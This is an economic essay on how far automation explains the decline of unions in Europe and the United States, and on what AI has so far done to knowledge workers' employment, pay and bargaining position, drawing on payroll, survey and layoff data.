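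A union agreement that protects jobs as well as pay can still leave out people who have not yet been hired. Suppose the union wins a job guarantee for its current members at $26 an hour and the same rate for new hires. The employer keeps the members, but each time one retires, it installs a machine that costs $23 an hour. Output still falls by $3 an hour, only later, and a young person who would have been hired loses $6 an hour by taking a $20 job instead. A starting rate of $22 would keep those jobs open, but existing members have reason to oppose it, because a growing number of lower-paid colleagues would make their own rate harder to defend.

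## How far automation explains the decline of unions

Automation largely destroyed the American newspaper printers' union. It is a weaker explanation for the decline of unions in general, because unions have also declined in industries with little automation.

About a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s. The share was 20.1 per cent in 1983, when the current official series begins, and 10.0 per cent in 2025. Nearly all of the fall since 1983 took place in private firms, where the share fell from about 17 per cent to 5.9 per cent. In government jobs it fell from about 37 per cent to 32.9 per cent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), 7.3 million union members now work in the public sector and 7.4 million in the private sector, although private firms employ more than five times as many people.

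The number of American workers with union representation rose by 463,000 in 2025 to 16.5 million, the most in 16 years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*. Because employment also grew, the share of workers represented rose only from 11.1 to 11.2 per cent.

Unions declined in most other rich countries as well. *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) cites figures showing that the average share of employees in a union across the OECD's mostly rich member countries fell from nearly 35 per cent in 1975 to below 20 per cent by the mid-2010s. In Britain the share fell from more than half in 1979 to little more than a fifth now, and in Germany from about a third in the 1950s to about a sixth in 2018. In Sweden it rose above 80 per cent in the 1990s and then fell to about two-thirds, roughly its level in the 1950s. In Canada it is about three in ten, much the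 same as in the mid-1960s.

### Fewer union jobs or fewer people joining

Automation can lower union density, the share of workers who are union members, by moving jobs. If machines take over work in unionised factories, the people who would have done it may end up in services where few workers are members. Automation can also discourage workers who keep their jobs from joining, because a union has less power to win a pay rise when the employer could replace its members. Either effect can produce the same fall in national density.

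| | Factory workers | Share in a union | Service workers | Share in a union | Overall density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 50% | 60 | 10% | 26% |
| Ten jobs move to services | 30 | 50% | 70 | 10% | 22% |
| Fewer factory workers join | 40 | 40% | 60 | 10% | 22% |

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 work in factories, where 50 per cent are union members, and 60 work in services, where 10 per cent are. If ten jobs move from factories to services and membership rates stay the same, factory members fall from 20 to 15 and service members rise from 6 to 7, so the total falls from 26 to 22. The total also falls to 22 if no jobs move but the factory membership rate drops to 40 per cent.

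The result also depends on which services grow. If the ten jobs moved to public hospitals where 60 per cent of staff were members, overall density would rise to 27 per cent.

### Robots in European regions

Most European countries publish only a national figure for union density, which makes it hard to compare regions with many robots and regions with few. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) estimated the missing regional and industry figures for 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018.

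They started with nine rounds of the European Social Survey, which asks people whether they belong to a union. For each country, they estimated how likely each type of person was to be a member, with types defined by sex, age, education, occupation, industry and region. They then used censuses to find how many people of each type lived in each region. If a region had only 70 nurses with a 40 per cent chance of being members and 30 waiters with a 10 per cent chance, its estimated union density would be 31 per cent.

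The estimates closely matched official regional figures from Norway and Finland and a large labour force survey in the United Kingdom. They also reproduced the average national decline of about 0.38 percentage points a year, or 6 points over the whole period.

Agnolin and colleagues measured each region's exposure to robots by the industries it had before robots became common. A region that had specialised in cars counts as more exposed than one that had specialised in food, because car makers went on to buy more robots. Strong unions may encourage employers to automate, which would hide some of the damage robots do to unions. Agnolin and colleagues therefore predicted robot adoption from advances in computing, which no regional union could affect.

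They found that 17 more robots per 100,000 workers over the previous three years lowered a region's union density by about 0.18 percentage points, or half a year's normal decline. This equals about a third of a standard deviation, but that standard deviation is small because it covers only the variation left after removing national trends and lasting differences between regions.

Agnolin and colleagues conclude that robots lowered union density mainly by shifting jobs away from more unionised industries. Industries that were more unionised in 2002 later adopted more robots, and industries that adopted more robots came to employ a smaller share of the workforce. Their summary for general readers, IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, explains that many of the growing service industries have small firms and high staff turnover, which make organising harder. Warehouse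 and delivery workers often work alone, for contractors that a client can easily replace.

There was no clear fall in union density within industries. One likely reason is that European manufacturers cut jobs mostly by hiring fewer people. Established workers are more likely than new recruits to be union members, so a factory that stops hiring can keep a high density while its union shrinks every year.

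This result about industries is less secure than the one about regions. In their main estimates, Agnolin and colleagues gave each country a single time trend for all its regions and industries. If welders in a region full of robots stopped joining unions while similar welders elsewhere kept joining, these estimates would barely show it. Other versions gave similar results, but the industry estimate that corrects for unions' influence on automation has a margin of error of about one point in either direction. The study is therefore good evidence that robots moved jobs away from unions, but much weaker evidence that they did not discourage anyone from joining.

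### The same survey, a different conclusion

Haapanala, Parolin and Marx (2022), in *Blame the Robots?*, concluded that robots had not reduced union membership. They combined the same European survey with American data, covering 18 European countries and the United States over the same years. After adjusting for differences between countries and for trends common to all of them, they found that countries that added robots faster did not lose significantly more members.

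They also calculated that union density in 2018 would have been 0.9 percentage points lower, on average, if each country's workforce had kept its 2002 mix of occupations, industries, ages and education. Changes in this mix had therefore slowed the decline of unions. Teachers and health professionals were among the workers most likely to be union members, while people in routine occupations, such as machine operators, were less likely than average to belong.

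The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The 0.9 points reflect every change in the workforce, including the growth of schools and hospitals, which had little to do with robots. Robots could have lowered union density by shrinking factories while governments raised it by hiring teachers and nurses, as in the hospital version of the example above.

The estimates of the effect of robots are also similar. Haapanala and colleagues estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers is associated with union density 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors they control for. With only 19 countries, the margin of error is more than two points either way, so they cannot distinguish this from no effect. The figures from Agnolin and colleagues imply a fall of about 1.1 points for the same increase in robots. Their estimate is more precise because they compared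 many regions within each country.

In the 19 countries, the average number of robots rose from 0.9 per 1,000 workers in 2002 to 2.5 in 2018. At 1.1 points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, that would have lowered union density by about 1.7 points, or just over a quarter of the 6-point fall in western Europe. The simpler estimate by Agnolin and colleagues, which does not correct for unions' influence on automation, implies 0.7 points, or about a tenth. Both figures are rough and assume that the regional effect also holds for whole countries and accumulates as robots are added.

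Most of the decline came from people in the same kinds of work becoming less likely to be union members, not from jobs moving between industries. Agnolin and colleagues estimate that union density fell by 3.8 percentage points a decade in the average region and 3.7 in the average industry.

### Robots in American districts

Balcázar argues that robots discourage workers from joining unions, partly by making strikes less costly to employers. Robots can also raise the pay of skilled workers, who then have less reason to join unions, which tend to narrow pay differences.

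He tested this with data on about 400 of the 435 American congressional districts between 2004 and 2014. He predicted robot adoption from the spread of robots in five European countries, to separate the effect of robots from local conditions. He found that one more robot per 1,000 workers each year cut the number of private-sector union members by 2.6 per cent a year, or about 700 people in a district. Robots did not affect public-sector unions, as expected, since factory robots can do few government jobs. Union density fell more where the share of graduates in the workforce had grown most between 1970 and 1990, which fits his explanation about skilled workers.

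Adding one robot per 1,000 workers every year would be about ten times the average pace in the 19 countries, which was about 0.1 a year. At that average pace, Balcázar's estimate implies a loss of about a quarter of one per cent of members a year. He cites an average fall in American density of 0.3 points a year since the 1950s. From a density of about 11 per cent, that is a loss of nearly 3 per cent of members a year, so robots would explain about a tenth of the decline.

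Even this small share is doubtful, because researchers take membership figures from the annual reports that unions file with the Department of Labor and assign all the members a union reports to the place where it has its office. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ahlquist and Thai, 2026) shows how large the resulting errors can be. New York's state teachers' union reports about 698,000 members, and counting them all at its office helps to give Albany County a union density of 210 per cent.

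Ahlquist and Thai compared figures from these reports with estimates based on a large government survey, using much the same method as Agnolin and colleagues. The two sources agreed well for whole states but only weakly for congressional districts, with a correlation of about 0.3. They did not repeat Balcázar's test, but when they estimated the effect of Chinese imports on local union density between 2007 and 2014, the sign of the result depended on the source.

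Becher and Stegmueller argue in *Machines Against Workers?* that the effect of robots on unions varies too much for an average to describe it well. Both helped compile the data that Balcázar used.

### Employers and the law

Many American labour researchers mainly blame politics. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer (2024) argue that deliberate policy decisions, rather than technology, have held down most workers' pay. The changes they hold responsible include the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, but they do not show what caused the decline of unions.

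The pattern of where and when unions shrank is better evidence for the political explanation. The sociologist Ruth Milkman, whom Haapanala and colleagues cite, points out that membership collapsed in every kind of private-sector work, including work with little exposure to machines or trade. American employers can campaign against a union before their workers vote on it, and about half of the states have "right-to-work" laws, which ban compulsory payments to unions. Workers there can receive union wages without contributing, so the union has less money to organise other workers.

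In 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed air traffic controllers who had ignored a court order to end their strike. The controllers lost their union even though machines had not taken over their work. Reagan also appointed opponents of unions to lead the board that runs union elections.

Car factories are useful to compare because companies use similar machines in different countries. Germany has the most robot-intensive car industry in Europe, and its main industrial union, IG Metall, still negotiates for the workers. IG Metall and the American car workers' union, the United Auto Workers, tried to organise German companies' plants in the American South. Haapanala and colleagues report that the attempt failed, largely because local managers fought it, but workers at Volkswagen's Tennessee plant voted to join the American union in 2024.

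Politics and technology can also reinforce each other. Balcázar argues that unions' strongest industries were already shrinking before the law became less favorable to unions, and that competition gave employers a reason to press for the legal changes. Unions with fewer members also have less money and fewer votes to resist such changes. His order of events fits the 1980s better than the earlier decades, because Congress first allowed right-to-work laws in 1947, when American unions were near their peak.

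### Imports and the move to services

Imports can remove union jobs, as robots can, and economists cannot always separate the two effects. Japanese car makers raised their share of the American market from 11 per cent in 1978 to 21 per cent in 1980. Balcázar attributes the gain largely to their more automated assembly lines. An American car worker could therefore lose a union job partly because of a robot in Japan, and economists would count the loss as an effect of trade.

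Haapanala and colleagues found that union density was about one point lower when a country's trade was larger by 10 per cent of its GDP. American evidence suggests a smaller overall effect. Agnolin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by John Ahlquist and Mitch Downey, which found that Chinese imports slightly reduced union membership in manufacturing but increased it in other sectors where unions are stronger, such as health care and education.

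The move to services has affected far more people than either imports or robots alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026) reports union density of 1.5 per cent in finance, 2.1 per cent in professional and business services, and 3.0 per cent in leisure and hospitality. Manufacturing's share of American employees has fallen from about a third in the mid-1950s to about a twelfth now. If factory workers were 30 percentage points more likely to be union members than people in the jobs that replaced theirs, this move would have lowered density by about 7.5 points, roughly a third of the total fall from about 33 per cent to 10.

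The 30-point gap is an assumption, but even a generous estimate of the gap leaves most of the decline unexplained. Fewer than one in ten American factory workers now belongs to a union, a share only slightly higher than among other private-sector workers. Jobs moving out of factories cannot explain why the remaining factories are mostly non-union. Employers opened new plants without unions, as American glass manufacturers had done in the 1890s, and often chose states with right-to-work laws.

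Automation also explains more of the move to services than robot figures suggest. Factories needed fewer people because output per worker rose faster than sales, as in Bessen's account of cotton, steel and cars. Much of the rise in output per worker came from ordinary machines and computers, which studies of robots do not count.

### Countries with robots and strong unions

Between 2002 and 2018 union density rose by about four percentage points in Belgium and Spain, although both have car industries that use robots. If automation were the main cause of union decline, density should have fallen in every country that automated heavily. Of the countries Haapanala and colleagues studied, Finland, Sweden and Denmark began with the highest density and lost the smallest proportion of it. The largest falls, of more than ten points, were in central and eastern Europe, where unions had also lost the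 role they had under communism.

Belgium, Finland, Sweden and Denmark have the "Ghent system", in which unions help to run unemployment insurance. This gives workers who fear losing their jobs an extra reason to join a union, so automation could even increase membership there. However, independent insurance funds have weakened the link between insurance and union membership in recent years.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, partly because strong unions may have led employers to buy robots. Balcázar also plots changes in robots and union density across OECD countries and finds that the two tend to move in opposite directions, but the plot does not control for other differences between them. Haapanala and colleagues looked at manufacturing alone and found almost no relationship.

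The comparison between the United States and Canada is more persuasive. Union density was about 30 per cent in both countries in the mid-1960s, and many of the same companies make cars and steel in both with similar equipment. Density is still close to 30 per cent in Canada but has fallen to 10 per cent in the United States. Canadian private-sector unions have declined too, and a large public sector accounts for part of the difference. But technology available to employers in both countries can hardly explain a gap of nearly 20 points.

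Robots probably account for between a tenth and a quarter of the decline of unions in western Europe since 2002. In the United States, all kinds of automation might account for as much as a third of the decline since the 1950s, if they caused most of the move out of manufacturing. These figures leave out any loss of bargaining power that made unions less attractive to workers who kept their jobs. Nobody has measured that loss reliably, and it could be substantial in industries where employers can credibly threaten to automate.

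Automation explains much more of the decline of craft unions, such as the printers' and the bottle blowers', than of the decline of American unions overall. Most American workers who don't belong to a union today work in shops, offices, hospitals and building sites, where the work still needs people.

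## What AI has done so far to knowledge workers' jobs

By late 2026, AI had not pushed large numbers of knowledge workers out of their jobs. Employers had hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of that decline it caused. American unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), though Amodei's warning that it could reach 10 to 20 per cent covers several more years.

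### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records up to June 2026 to update a study they first published in August 2025. They followed the same firms from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

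They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, and construction is not. The table compares employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Workers | Employment in June 2026 (November 2022 = 100) |
|---|---|
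| Whole sample | 106 |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups of occupations | 89 |
| Aged 22–25, other three groups | 110 |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | 98 |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups of occupations | 110 |

Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 11 per cent in absolute terms. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is a relative decline, which compares the 89 with the 110 that exposed occupations would have reached if they had kept pace with the others. Some young people evidently found work in less exposed occupations, but not enough to make up the whole loss.

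These figures do not count displaced workers, because the age group had almost entirely different members by the end of the period. Somebody aged 22 in November 2022 was 25 or 26 by June 2026. Employment in the group fell because firms recruited fewer people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, in exposed occupations as much as in others. New entrants bore most of the loss, as they did in English bootmaking.

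The fall also depended on how people used AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over a task completely or get help with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell furthest in occupations where a larger share of users' tasks were handed over completely. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a fall of 8 to 10 per cent for this age group, about 4 per cent for people in their late twenties, and less than 1 per cent for those over 50. Where people mostly used Claude for help, young workers' employment did not fall in this way.

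Pay has barely changed. Among people who stayed with one employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, but this was true at every age. Young recruits' starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs, so a fall in these would not show up.

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed but their numbers did not, because merchants could cut piece rates whenever they liked. Employers seldom cut salaries, so if AI reduces the value of knowledge work, it will probably affect hiring for salaried jobs first and pay later. Freelance translators and illustrators are more like the weavers because they agree a price for each job.

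### How much of the gap AI caused

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Several other things changed at about the same time.

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that higher rates may explain the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points. The adjustment is imperfect because the estimates of how occupations respond come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods.

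Lambert and Schindler think remote work explains much of the pattern, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis on the payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a smaller share of young people among new recruits. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, which may explain the different results.

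Frank and colleagues found that conditions in exposed occupations were already getting worse before ChatGPT. Part of this decline was the end of a boom. By mid-2020, during the pandemic, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall brought them back to their 2018 and 2019 position by around November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards, and the end of the boom cannot easily explain them.

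Education is a bigger problem for the study. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved, from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is better if employers wanted fewer young graduates for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at what formal education teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

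The payroll sample may also overstate the gap nationally, because large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of it than of the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that most of the discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration, and that some of it reflects changes to how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also cite government administrative records that show a pattern similar to theirs.

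The headline figure is also now measured differently. Earlier versions led with a 13 per cent fall, adjusted for events at individual firms. That adjusted estimate has become more sensitive to the exact method, and the new version leads with a simpler comparison, which gives 19 per cent. On that simpler measure the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points, not by the 6 points between the two headline figures.

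The evidence that AI has had some effect is fairly good, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, did not appear among experienced workers, and was largest where people hand whole tasks to AI. The size of the effect is much less certain. It could easily be half the headline figure, and smaller still across the whole country.

### Studies that find little effect

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have data on which occupations AI could affect, but not on which firms use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) have data on both for Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since ChatGPT's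 release.

They found no difference in earnings, hours or hourly wages in any of the 11 occupations, or even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. Most Danish workers in these occupations negotiate with their employer every year, so pay had a chance to adjust.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. That is the best evidence that something other than AI caused the decline. It is not conclusive, because about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to support their use, which makes the two groups of workplaces less distinct. Firms might also have stopped recruiting juniors before adopting AI because they expected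 it to improve. The records end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly drafted text and answered questions and could not yet carry out long programming tasks alone.

Studies of the whole American labour market have also found little effect from AI on jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites two reviews from June 2026. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment or unemployment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

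These results are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the more exposed occupations. An 11 per cent fall in the number of young workers in those occupations amounts to about 0.6 per cent of all employment, too little to change the national mix of occupations much.

### Call centres

Call centres are the clearest case of a whole occupation shrinking. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009, but it has now done so for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall is the steepest.

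The decline works out at about 2 per cent a year. Call centres normally lose staff much faster than that, so employers could have made the whole reduction by not replacing people who left. But in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs examined, only 10.8 per cent of those who changed occupation moved into the growing fields of technical support, customer success, and software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

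The timing of the worldwide decline is consistent with AI as a cause, but job growth in the Philippines complicates that explanation. Contact centres and related firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4 per cent, and now employ 1.68 million. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, so some of the work may have moved rather than disappeared. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software removes the language barrier. The Straits Times points out that Philippine employment might also have grown faster without AI.

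### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October and 28 per cent of that month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of the year, about 21 per cent of all announced cuts.

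That is roughly 13,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people employers nationwide ordinarily lay off or dismiss each month. Total announced cuts were 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

A single announcement can dominate a month's figures. In November, makers of consumer products announced 16,807 job cuts and employers in Ohio announced 15,790. That month Procter & Gamble, based in Cincinnati, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. This plan probably accounts for most of both figures, and perhaps for most of the AI total. Many of these jobs are not knowledge work, because product supply largely means factories and distribution. Ordinary departures over four years could also cover much of the reduction.

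Outsiders can seldom check the reason a company gives for layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing legal notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. According to The National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. Either AI caused very few large layoffs in New York, or companies give the labour department different reasons than they give investors.

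Both explanations are plausible. Companies can present a cut as progress by blaming AI, when the real cause may be falling sales. Ticking the box requires them to name the technology and may prompt awkward questions from staff. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill from January, would require employers to disclose AI's part in workforce reductions, but it would still rely on them to report on themselves.

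Checking whether AI replaced dismissed workers would require knowing which tasks they did and who or what does them now. Payroll records could show whether the firm later recruited for the same work or moved it abroad. Some companies have laid off call-centre staff and rehired them soon afterwards, according to *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data show no mass replacement of workers (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that AI-exposed graduates in California have been laid off at higher rates.

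### Barnett's factors applied to programmers and translators

Barnett could estimate the linotype's displacing power because the output of both hand compositors and machine operators was measured in ems of type. Programming has no comparable unit, so if a company's engineers contributed 45 times as much code a day with a model as they did before, we could not estimate the model's displacing power from that increase alone.

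It would be a mistake to put the model's displacing power at 45. A longer program is not necessarily a better one, and much of the extra code would probably be work that nobody would have paid an engineer to write, like some of the newspaper pages that followed the linotype. Programmers also do much besides writing code. If writing code takes a share *c* of their time and a model makes it *k* times faster, output per programmer rises by a factor of

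1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ *k*)

If *k* is 45 and coding is 30 per cent of the job, the factor is about 1.4. If the model also speeds up testing, debugging and documentation by as much, raising *c* to 90 per cent, the factor is about 8, the same as the stone-planer's. AI's power to displace programmers therefore depends much more on how much of the job it takes over than on how fast it writes code.

The evidence is firmer in customer support, because firms count the problems their staff solve. One study found that an AI assistant raised the number solved per hour by 15 per cent. At that rate, a centre with 100 agents would need 87 to handle the same number of calls. A model that handles the whole call is more like the Owens bottle machine. According to the LessWrong essay, a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and would cost pennies with AI.

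AI has spread quickly by Barnett's standards. The linotype took about ten years to spread through its trade, but within two years of ChatGPT's release most Danish employers in exposed occupations had taken some initiative on chatbots. This does not mean that whole departments have converted to AI. Even at the Danish workplaces that offered the most support, 28 per cent of workers used chatbots daily and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. Translators have had far longer than programmers to adjust, because free machine translation first went online in the late 1990s.

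Growth in demand could protect programmers, because many firms want more software than they can afford. By Bessen's reasoning, employment grows only if the elasticity of demand is greater than one divided by labour's share of the price. If programmers' pay is 70 per cent of the price of software, the elasticity has to exceed 1.4. If spending on AI brings that share down to 35 per cent, the elasticity has to exceed 2.9. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, but AI is not the obvious cause, because the models of that time could do little programming on their own.

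Growing demand for translation may not help translators. Fortune reports research finding that machine translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. Sellers gained, but the additional listings needed no translators, whereas every extra newspaper page needed a typesetter. Translators gain only if some of the new trade leads to contracts, court cases or advertising that clients do not trust a machine to translate.

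Knowledge workers may be more mobile than stonecutters, who had to follow their work to the quarries, because many knowledge jobs can be done from anywhere. In the Danish study, chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, and those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers'. But people who move by choice usually do better than people who have to, and many of the moves were into IT support and office work, which are themselves highly exposed to AI. The call-centre workers who ended up in similar jobs for less pay are probably a better guide to what happens when an occupation shrinks.

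The old skill keeps its value where somebody has to judge the model's output. It paid to give an expensive linotype to a fast operator, but a chatbot is cheap, and the reason to employ an expert is to avoid costly mistakes. Suppose a model drafts a document and a person spends an hour checking it. A novice earns $30 an hour and misses a serious error in one document out of 50, while an expert earns $80 and misses one in 500. If an error costs $5,000, the average cost per document, including errors, is $130 with the novice and $90 with the expert. If an error costs $500, the novice costs $40 and the expert $81. An expert translator of contracts might therefore keep most of the wage premium, while an expert translator of product listings might lose it.

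This also helps explain why young workers have done worst. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on knowledge learned from books, while older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on experience. Much of the result for young workers disappears after controlling for education, but the result for older workers does not. A firm that uses AI to do its beginners' work saves money now but will have fewer experienced people later. For this reason, J. C. Punongbayan, writing in the Straits Times, wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships.

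### Whether AI is unlike earlier machines

Earlier machines each took over one kind of work, and people could move to another. When dial telephones replaced switchboards, young women became typists, waitresses and secretaries. Language models write letters, answer telephones, translate and program, so the occupations that displaced workers might move to are exposed at the same time. According to Platypus Economics, mechanised bootmaking created work for accountants and clerks, two of the 11 exposed occupations in the Danish study.

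Anthropic has published a scenario in which AI becomes more productive than people at most knowledge work, nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job by 2030, and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* describes it as the most extreme of three scenarios. Total pay would still rise if the economy grew by more than a third, but much of it would go to different people. The job losses follow largely from the assumption about productivity, so the scenario is not evidence that they will happen. Anthropic also has an interest in investors believing that AI can do the work. It told them that its potential market is about $40 trillion a year, a figure it derived largely from what knowledge workers earn.

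The best reply is that less exposed occupations are still absorbing young workers. They employed 10 per cent more 22- to 25-year-olds in June 2026 than in November 2022. But total employment in that age group fell slightly in the payroll sample while every older group grew, so these occupations have not absorbed everyone. We also can't tell from headcounts whether a graduate who trained as a programmer has found a job as good.

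AI also improves faster than earlier machines did. On one set of programming problems, the best models solved 4.4 per cent in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. The Owens machine took about ten years to progress from making heavy beer bottles to making small medicine bottles, and every factory that wanted the improvement had to install it. An improved model can reach all its users the same day. If the slow spread of machinery protected the bootmakers, knowledge workers cannot count on the same protection.

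However, firms still need time to reorganise their work, and better models have not yet sped up the losses. On the simple measure, the gap for young American workers reached 15 per cent in the 32 months to July 2025, or between 5 and 6 points a year. It widened by about 4 points in the next eleven months, even though models had become much more capable. This is reassuring about the pace so far, but losses could still speed up. Bottle blowers were in short supply in 1907, two years after the Owens machine arrived and just before it replaced thousands of them.

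The most fundamental difference from earlier automation may be that AI can also learn the new tasks it creates. Factories that installed machines needed mechanics because the machines could not repair themselves. In Denmark, about 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks where their employer offered support, and about 8 per cent where it did not. They reviewed the model's output, wrote rules for its use or fitted it into existing work, and a better model could do some of this too.

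Platypus Economics argues that people can easily picture the jobs a machine will destroy but not the ones nobody has invented yet. That was true of every earlier transition, and it is a good reason to distrust forecasts of permanent mass unemployment, but it does not show that people will do the new work. They will probably do some of it, because clients may want a person to take responsibility for a diagnosis or a contract, and many callers prefer to speak to a human.

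Even if AI could do everything better than people, computing power would still be limited, so people would have work wherever the computers were more useful for something else. But that work might pay little. If a model can do an hour of a translator's work for $5, and there is enough computing power for everyone who wants it, no client who is satisfied with the result will pay a translator more than $5 for that work. Handloom weavers were in much the same position by the 1830s, when they had to match the price of factory cloth.

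## The bargaining position of knowledge workers

Most knowledge workers face AI with far less protection than the printers or the dockers had. About 94 per cent of the men who ran linotypes in North American printing offices belonged to the printers' union in 1904, while only 3.7 per cent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belonged to any union in 2025. Hollywood's writers and actors and some journalists are exceptions, and their contracts are the best evidence of what unions can win.

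### Who has a union

The table uses American figures for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The occupation figures include government employees, but the industry figures cover only private firms.

| | Employees (millions) | Union members | Covered by a union contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occupations** | | | |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.5 | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Business and financial operations | 9.1 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
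| Arts, entertainment, sport and media | 2.4 | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Legal | 1.6 | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 15.8 | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| Education, training and libraries | 9.4 | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| **Private industries** | | | |
| Finance | 4.7 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Professional and technical services | 11.9 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Publishing, except internet | 0.4 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Film and sound recording | 0.4 | 11.0% | 12.8% |

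The estimates for small groups are unreliable. Union membership in legal jobs appears to have risen from 5.4 to 7.3 per cent in a single year, but only a quarter of the survey's sample gets the union questions, and no data were collected in October 2025 because of a government shutdown.

Unions often quote a higher figure for professionals. IFPTE's *Department for Professional Employees Reports Union Membership and Density Among Professionals Grew*, a notice from a union of engineers and technical staff, gives 6.6 million members and a density of 10.5 per cent. These match the Bureau's totals for all managers and professionals. Teachers, librarians and health professionals make up 63 per cent of the members, and density among the rest is about 5.5 per cent.

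Pay helps to explain why so few programmers have organised, since a programmer who could get a rise by threatening to leave had little need of a union. Among full-time staff in computer and mathematical jobs, union members earned a median of $1,665 a week and non-union workers $2,045. In arts, entertainment and media jobs, the medians were $2,032 for members and $1,387 for non-union workers. The Bureau did not compare similar workers, so neither gap measures a union wage premium.

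If AI reduces what other employers will offer, workers gain less by threatening to leave, and a union becomes more attractive. But by then a strike may do the employer less harm. Pearce (2026), in *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common*, observes that media unions tend to form in bad times. Hollywood's actors and writers organised in the 1930s, when failing studios were cutting their pay.

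### What American employers must bargain over

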